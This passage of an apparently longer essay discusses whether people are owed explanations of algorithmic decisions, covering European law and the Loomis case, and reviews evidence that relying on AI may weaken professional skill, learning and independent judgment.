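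Some people would rather have a machine decide. If a patient knowingly chooses the machine because it makes fewer mistakes than the doctor, it is hard to see how this degrades the patient. A right to a human decision could let people waive it, as defendants can often waive a jury trial. Susienka might still object on behalf of doctors, who would get less practice at making serious decisions. Susienka leaves public debate to settle which decisions the right should cover.

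### Should an opaque machine have the job at all?

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that people who call for explainable AI apply the requirement to the machine when it should apply to the decision. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, because she hurt someone, but he accepts "I don't know" when she suddenly starts to dance. It would make no sense to require that children themselves be explainable. He concludes that society should work out which decisions need an explanation and not use machine learning to make them. Banks and courts could still automate those decisions with programs whose rules a person wrote.

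Opaque machines could then still be used for many other tasks. When a bank's program flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can simply confirm the payment. Robbins also describes a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and detected the signs 30 seconds sooner on average. More people would die if emergency services refused to use it because it can't give reasons.

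Robbins adds that making the machines explainable wouldn't help with the decisions that do need reasons. To use a machine's explanation, someone has to know which considerations are acceptable. If they already know that, Robbins argues, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

A bank may be sure that income, debt and savings are fair grounds for a decision without knowing how much each should count. A learning program can work out the weights from past loans, and the result can be a formula short enough to print on the refusal letter. People can also recognise a bad reason without a list of all the good ones. A loan officer who had never thought about applicants' height would still reject "the applicant is short" as a reason for refusing a loan.

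Robbins's distinction is also hard to apply to some decisions. He says decisions that can cause harm need explanations, but he exempts a program that checks photographs of moles for cancer, although a missed melanoma can kill. He reasons that a positive result leads only to a biopsy, that the program outperforms dermatologists, and that nobody requires dermatologists to explain what a malignant mole looks like. These are sensible reasons for using the program, but they concern how well people can check it and what the alternative is, not whether it can do harm.

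Robbins's rule wouldn't have helped Loomis much either. It keeps opaque learning systems out of sentencing, but COMPAS may have been a simple formula that its owner refused to reveal. Robbins regards deliberate concealment as an important but separate problem.

### Fewer mistakes or more reasons

If an opaque machine makes fewer mistakes than one that gives reasons, the people it decides about may be better off with the opaque one. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no such right, because an explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what they need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Ferreira adds that people can often benefit from guidance they don't understand. For example,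 a child who stays away from a hot stove because a parent said so avoids the burn as well as one who knows why the stove is dangerous.

A small calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a welfare office decides 1,000 claims. A program with readable rules gets 100 of them wrong, while an opaque network gets only 60 wrong. If the readable program's reasons help people overturn 30 of its 100 errors, 70 remain, and the network does better. If they help people overturn 50, only 50 remain, and the readable program does better. Let $E_r$ and $E_o$ be the errors of the readable and the opaque system, and $c$ the share of errors that people correct because they were given reasons. The readable system leaves fewer errors when

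$$E_r(1-c) < E_o, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad c > 1 - \frac{E_o}{E_r} = 1 - \frac{60}{100} = 0.4.$$

The calculation assumes that nobody overturns the network's errors and that appeals never reverse a correct decision. Even so, it shows that to choose between the two programs, the office has to know how many people appeal and how often they succeed, as well as how accurate each program is. Vredenburgh's free experts would raise $c$, so a country that pays for them has more reason to prefer the readable program than a country that doesn't.

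Counting errors leaves out the value of reasons to people who were correctly refused, who may want to know how to qualify next time. It also works only if people agree on how to count them. Lazar replies to the argument from accuracy that medicine is special because doctors can measure how well a treatment works, patients have good grounds to trust a well-run health service, and both want the patient to recover. Loomis and the prosecutor did not want the same thing. Researchers can test whether a tool predicts new arrests, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that a sentence also has purposes such as retribution and deterrence, which COMPAS was not designed to address. Even a perfect forecast would not answer a defendant's objection that six years is more than the crime deserves.

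### What European law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the exception is for contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

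The word "solely" excludes many decisions from the rule, since a bank can have an employee approve each refusal. The EU Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The GDPR also gives people a right of access, under Article 15, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer couldn't afford it. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure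 and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A firm can often give that last kind of explanation even for a network that nobody understands. It can run the program again with an income of €2,000 instead of €1,800 and see whether the answer changes. The customer learns how to get a contract, but not why €2,000 is a reasonable requirement, so the explanation is more useful for planning than for challenging the rule. The word "actually" makes it harder for firms to explain a simpler imitation of their program instead.

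The ruling also requires a firm that claims a trade secret to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges ruled on COMPAS without seeing how it worked. Vredenburgh notes that American lenders must tell people the principal reasons for refusing them a loan, so rejected applicants are entitled to more explanation than Loomis was.

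Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions in which a person played a real part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, including many systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits and the courts. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements.

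Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for the listed systems, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, to as late as 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on that classification, so a postponement could mean that Article 86 takes effect before there are any systems it covers. Whether people can rely on it before December 2027 depends on the latest amendments to the Act.

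### From single decisions to government

A right to an explanation helps one person at a time, but Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks what happens to democracy when governments make more and more of their decisions with algorithms that citizens can't follow. He uses the term "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise and limit what people can do. On his account, public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand how they are made. Algorithms might therefore improve the decisions and still make government less legitimate.

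The argument resembles an old one against rule by experts. Even if some people know better than everyone else what the government should do, that doesn't entitle them to rule. Danaher considers whether people could resist algocracy or find a way to live with it, and is pessimistic about both. Resistance would mean giving up real benefits, while having people review the algorithms may not restore enough understanding.

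Most citizens already don't understand how a central bank sets interest rates. They rely on representatives who can question the bank's officials, and on journalists and economists who can follow the answers. Algorithms pose a new threat only when the officials can't follow the reasoning either, because then nobody can answer the representatives' questions. Lazar compares a community in that position to someone who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well. That person is less in charge of their own life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why.

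A government could hand over power to programs without ever deciding to. Estimating the risk that Loomis would reoffend was a narrow task, but if every judge in a state followed such estimates, the program would in effect determine who goes to prison, although no legislature had voted to give it that power. Danaher's algocracy could come about in this way, one task at a time. Keeping such programs under democratic control would then require knowing how they work as well as having the legal power to overrule them. Legislators who wanted to change how COMPAS treats men and women, for example, would first have to find out how it treats them now.

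## Does relying on machine reasoning weaken the ability to think for oneself?

Representatives can question a program on citizens' behalf only if enough people can still reason about its subject without its help. In November 2026 the philosophy department at Trinity College in Connecticut voted unanimously to ban AI from its courses to protect that ability. Students may not even use it to summarise a reading or suggest ideas (Weinberg, 2026, *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*). The policy describes philosophy as training in how to think, read, write and live ethically, and states that AI "undermines all of these goals".

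Whether relying on machine reasoning weakens the ability to think for oneself depends partly on what thinking for oneself requires. Epistemic autonomy means governing one's beliefs by one's own reasoning, including reasoning about whom to rely on. Philosophers disagree about how much of the reasoning behind a belief a person has to do personally.

### Working it out, or choosing whom to believe

In 2006 the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker described an ideal of complete self-reliance, in which a person believes only what they have found out for themselves. Fricker doesn't recommend it to human beings. A creature with far greater powers might manage it, but a person who tried would not even know their own date of birth. Fricker thinks it is rational to accept what others tell us when we know they are better placed to judge. A milder version of the ideal asks people to work things out for themselves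 only where it matters most, such as in their profession or in moral questions, and Trinity's policy seems close to this.

Linda Zagzebski treats autonomy as self-government. People can govern their beliefs well while believing someone else, if they judge, carefully and honestly, that doing so will bring them closer to the truth than working alone. On this view, a patient who chooses a good doctor and follows the doctor's advice is still thinking for herself.

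An unexplained conclusion prevents self-reliance, because a radiologist who sees only an output of 0.83 from the classifier has no reasoning to work through. It threatens self-government only if the user can't judge the source. A radiologist who knows how often the classifier has been right about similar patients is still in charge of her own beliefs. Someone who believes a chatbot about a rash because it sounds confident lacks that control, and even a page of reasons would help only if they could assess it.

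Self-government can depend on self-reliance, though, because judging a source often takes some skill in its subject. In the earlier example, a doctor who was right about 75 per cent of scans disagreed with the machine in 300 cases out of 1,000, and those contained 75 of the machine's 100 errors. Suppose that after ten years of following the machine, the doctor is right only 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are still independent, the number of disagreements is

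$$1000 \times (0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6) = 420,$$

and these contain only 60 of the machine's errors. A second specialist who reviews the disagreements now has to read 120 more scans and finds 15 fewer mistakes. If the doctor's skill fell to the level of a coin toss, the disagreements would be no better a guide to the machine's errors than a random pile of scans.

If the doctor lost the skill, the hospital could still test the machine against biopsies, but it would lose a check that works before anyone operates. According to Lange, one advantage of weighing a machine's output alongside one's own reasons is that users stay engaged and so keep more of their expertise. That assumes expertise fades when people stop using it, which researchers have begun to test.

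### The endoscopists in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of skill. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

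*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the program arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop was probably not due to chance.

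It is less clear that AI caused the drop in adenoma detection. The AI days were chosen at random, but this comparison is between an earlier period and a later one, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the patients. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

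The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the fourteen men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4, a change small enough to be chance. The largest falls were at the centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that rates there may simply have returned to normal after an unusually good period. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients even with the program switched on. Perhaps the program made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or these patients had fewer adenomas to find.

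To separate these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use the program and others to work without it, then later compare both groups without it. The evidence so far is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

If the Polish doctors did lose skill, it was probably mainly because they got less practice at searching the parts of the screen the program hadn't marked. The program's opacity probably mattered less, since a doctor can look at a marked spot and judge it without knowing why the program marked it.

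### Students who had to do without

School experiments can give better evidence of cause because researchers can randomly assign students to use the machine. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. Some students practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, others used a version that withheld answers and gave hints based on their teachers' guidance, and a third group used neither.

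*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports results for nearly a thousand students. In practice sessions, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, some students copied the chatbot's wrong answers without understanding them, and students misjudged how much they had learned.

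These students had failed to acquire a skill, which may be worse than losing one, because an experienced endoscopist who gets out of practice at least knows what good work looks like.

A shorter experiment suggests that reliance on AI can also affect effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, and 191 of them had an AI assistant that would solve a problem if they typed "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. People who had used it did worse and were more likely to skip questions, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. People don't forget fractions in a few minutes, so they had probably become less willing to try, an effect that might wear off quickly.

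Other experiments have found benefits. The most careful review is AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection met their standard for showing cause and effect. AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, though neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who had asked for explanations than among those who had the AI draft their essays. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

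The economist David Deming, once an AI sceptic, now thinks AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for students who do their own thinking first. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), he counts 75 studies, of which 49 had broadly positive results, 16 had mixed or null results and 10 had negative results. But the value of this tally depends on the quality of the studies, and *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in reviews of this research, all of which had reached favourable conclusions.

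Most of the studies in the Stanford review that tested students' use of AI took place in universities rather than schools, and Walker and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether learning gains last. Neither this evidence nor an experiment that lasts a term can therefore show what happens to someone who grows up with these machines.

### Cognitive surrender

People may keep their ability to reason but not use it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, from "cognitive surrender", in which they adopt the machine's answer as their own without examining it.

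Researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, chosen at random. It gave a short rationale with each answer.

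In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on roughly half the puzzles and followed its wrong answers about four times out of five. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20 to 42 per cent.

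Because chance decided when the chatbot was wrong, these results show that its errors caused some of the participants' errors. They don't show that people reasoned worse afterwards. They also don't show that following the chatbot was foolish. If it is right with probability $a$, and people use it as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy in per cent is

$$31.5 + (71.0 - 31.5)\,a, \qquad \text{which exceeds } 45.8 \text{ when } a > \frac{14.3}{39.5} \approx 0.36.$$

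So access to the chatbot would have raised people's overall accuracy as long as it was right at least a little more than a third of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be the best policy. They can't tell participants who never checked the answer from those who read the rationale and found it convincing.

The participants' confidence is more worrying. With a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, their average accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, but their confidence rose by almost 12. Confidence didn't fall noticeably for people who received more wrong answers. Relying on a source well requires noticing when it is bad, and most people didn't on these puzzles.

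### Do explanations protect the user?

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a reason with every answer, and people still accepted its wrong answers. The study had no comparison group that received answers without reasons, so the reasons may have helped a little, had no effect, or made the wrong answers more persuasive.

The Turkish experiment seems to favour machines that guide people over machines that just answer, but the tutor did more than withhold answers. It also had better information from teachers, while the ordinary chatbot sometimes misled students. Walker and colleagues describe a newer experiment, by Cao and colleagues, that had the opposite result. It gave 199 American college students feedback on practice questions. Those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. All of the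 students eventually got the answers, so this experiment also doesn't show what an explanation adds.

In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested whether people learn from simulated AI advice about nutrition. People who received a recommendation and an explanation made better choices but learned nothing, while those who received only the explanation, and had to draw the conclusion themselves, made better choices and also learned. If this holds more widely, a machine that explains does less harm mainly when people still have to reach the conclusion themselves, because an explanation is easy to skip when the answer comes with it.

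A hospital may want its machine to draw the conclusion, since a doctor who has to draw it will sometimes get it wrong. Students can be left to draw their own conclusions, because a wrong answer on a practice sheet harms nobody. The best machine for treating patients may therefore be a poor one for training doctors.

### Taking a moral answer on trust

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, the ability to explain in her own words why eating meat is wrong and to work out what follows in a slightly different case, such as eating oysters.

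Hills values understanding because it helps people act well in new situations and justify themselves to others, and because it lets them act for the right reasons. In Hills's example, Eleanor doesn't act for the right reasons, because she gives up meat on a friend's word and not because of anything about animals. Accepting a stranger's word about train times doesn't raise the same worry, because a traveller only needs to catch the right train.

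A machine that gave moral verdicts without reasons would leave all its users in Eleanor's position. Giving reasons could help them out of it. Those reasons need not reflect how the machine reached its verdict, because Eleanor can examine an argument about animal suffering for herself, as she could a proof.

Paulina Sliwa has defended taking moral advice. A manager deciding whether to dismiss a close friend may know that she is biased and ask a colleague what would be fair. Following the colleague's answer seems more responsible than trusting her own judgment. Hills can agree that people should sometimes defer and still hold that those who always do have missed something. But deferring is harder to justify when the adviser is a machine. The manager has probably seen how her colleague behaves over many years, whereas no test can confirm a machine's moral answers the way a biopsy can confirm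 a diagnosis. Deferring to the machine then also threatens her self-government, because she can't establish how good her source is.

In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a way around this, an artificial moral adviser. Users would enter their own principles, and the program would gather the relevant facts and apply those principles consistently, unaffected by tiredness or self-interest. Someone who cares about the environment could ask it what to buy for supper and get an answer based on more information than a shopper would have time to collect. They argue that this respects autonomy because the standards are the user's own.

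The proposal works best when the user's principles settle the answer, but often they don't. Beef causes several times as much greenhouse gas per kilogram as chicken, yet one cow provides as much meat as a hundred chickens or more. A shopper who wants to limit both emissions and the number of animals killed has to decide which matters more. If the adviser chooses a weighting, it makes the moral decision for her, so she does the moral thinking only if it leaves the conflict for her to resolve. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer an assistant that leaves such decisions to users, questioning them as Socrates did and pointing out inconsistencies. That would serve Hills's purpose better, though it wouldn't save the shopper much time.

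### Judgment needs practice

Aristotle held that people become generous by doing what a generous person would do, until they can see for themselves how much to give, to whom and when. He called this ability phronesis, or practical wisdom. In 2015 Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued that machines could cause "moral deskilling" by taking away occasions to practise it. A soldier who leaves targeting to a weapon, or a family that leaves a grandparent's care to a robot, gets fewer chances to learn.

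Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman extend this worry to office work. Deciding whom to hire or whether to approve a loan requires people to weigh the details of each case, and many adults do this more at work than anywhere else. They grant that algorithms may become fairer than people, but object that people who no longer make such decisions will become worse at making decisions of any kind.

The case of Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, illustrates how people can lose the use of their judgment. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer sentenced him to 11 months and let him work during the day so that he could keep supporting his family. A higher court insisted on the minimum term of two years. Forer imposed it and then resigned, because she no longer had a use for her judgment. A fixed rule rather than a machine removed her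 discretion, which suggests that the danger comes from losing discretion, whether or not anyone can explain what replaces it.

The argument assumes that practical wisdom fades without use and that skill gained in one area carries over to others. Nobody has established either claim. A manager who stops reading job applications still uses judgment to settle quarrels among staff and decide what to tell a dying parent. Practice also teaches little without feedback. A loan officer who never learns what happened to the applicants she refused could go on making the same mistake for thirty years. But if Vallor is right, the loss would be hard to detect, because the people who needed to notice it would be those whose judgment had declined.

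### When the unexplained answers add up

In 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called answers without explanations "intellectual debt". Like financial debt, it may be worth taking on. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone could explain how it worked, and people can enjoy a good pizza recipe invented by a program without knowing why the ingredients go together. Zittrain worries about what happens when such answers accumulate.

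One reason is that systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking more than a million dollars each for a book about flies. One automatically set its price slightly below its rival's, and the other set its price well above:

$$A = 0.9983\,B, \qquad B = 1.270589\,A.$$

Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds, and one of the real copies reached nearly $24 million. Each rule made sense on its own and was simple enough to explain in a sentence, and Eisen worked out both from a few days of prices. With two learned systems, even someone with full access to both might not be able to predict what they would do together.

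Zittrain gives other reasons. Without a theory, people can't predict where a method should fail and have to discover each failure separately, and nobody keeps a list of where unexplained answers are in use. Success also weakens the motive to look for explanations. A company that can predict which drugs will work has less reason to pay for research into why. Each decision not to investigate may be sensible, but together these decisions leave a field unable to correct its errors.

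Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, fear that scientists who rely on AI tools won't notice the gaps in their own understanding. In 2024 they described three illusions that these tools could encourage. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. And they may think a tool is neutral, although it reflects the data and choices behind it. If most laboratories use the same few tools, fewer people will approach a problem in a way that could expose a shared mistake. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists could produce more while understanding less, a complaint mathematicians already had about the proofs of 2026.

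The prediction that scientists may overestimate how well they understand results from AI is based on psychological research in other situations. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the objects work. Researchers could run the same test on scientists using results from AI. The test might also correct the overconfidence of those who take it.

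### Experts, notebooks and calculators

One reply to all these worries is that people already depend on experts without seeming to lack autonomy. This works well against anyone who demands complete self-reliance, as Fricker saw. It is weaker against Zittrain, because other experts can notice when a colleague's usual advice no longer applies, but perhaps nobody can do this for an opaque machine.

Another reply is that a tool can become part of the mind that uses it. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs in a notebook. When he looks up a museum's address, they argued, the notebook plays the role that memory plays for others, so it is part of his mind. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies this argument to current machines. People have always thought with tools, and Plato already recorded the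 complaint that writing would ruin memory. Clark notes that human Go players began to make more original moves after machines surpassed them. He thinks people should learn to judge when to trust their new tools, instead of trying to think without them.

Clark and Chalmers noted that Otto had consciously accepted each entry in his notebook at some point, which is why it was there. A chatbot's user has not accepted its answer before it appears, so someone who adopts the answer unread is repeating what another source told them more than extending their mind. Clark's advice to learn when to trust a tool restates the self-governing ideal, and Shaw and Nave's participants were bad at judging when to trust one.

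Still, the extended-mind reply raises a fair question about why unaided skill matters if the tool is always there. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose we accept that figure, and also that exposure to AI lowers doctors' unaided rate by 6 points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If the program is unavailable for a share $u$ of examinations, patients do better overall than before it arrived when

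$$36.5\,(1-u) + 22.4\,u > 28.4, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad u < \frac{8.1}{14.1} \approx 0.57.$$

On these figures, the program's benefit outweighs the lost skill unless the program is switched off more than half the time. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the 8.1 points overstate the benefit. If the doctors in those trials had already lost skill through using AI, their unaided results were too low a baseline and made the program look better than it was. In Poland, the rate with the program on was lower than the rate before it was introduced.

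One reply is that people also worried calculators would weaken students' arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at arithmetic on paper. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, when long-term use seemed to hold back average students. This suggests that children can safely use calculators for arithmetic if they are still taught it, and perhaps if they don't start too early.

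A calculator, though, leaves its user to decide which sum to do, which is why Shaw and Nave use it as an example of offloading. A student who gives a language model the whole problem hands over that decision too. The student then only has to check the answer, but checking takes the skill that the student has not practised. Similarly, if the classifier reads the scans, the radiologist's remaining work is to notice when it is wrong.

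The hospital might preserve that skill by having radiologists read some scans before they see the classifier's output. This would take more of the radiologists' time, but patients would lose nothing, since the classifier would still read every scan. It may not work. In two of the experiments that Walker and colleagues reviewed, requiring students to try a task before getting help from AI, or giving help only when they asked for it, did not significantly improve learning. But those students were acquiring a skill, and an experienced radiologist may need much less practice to keep one.
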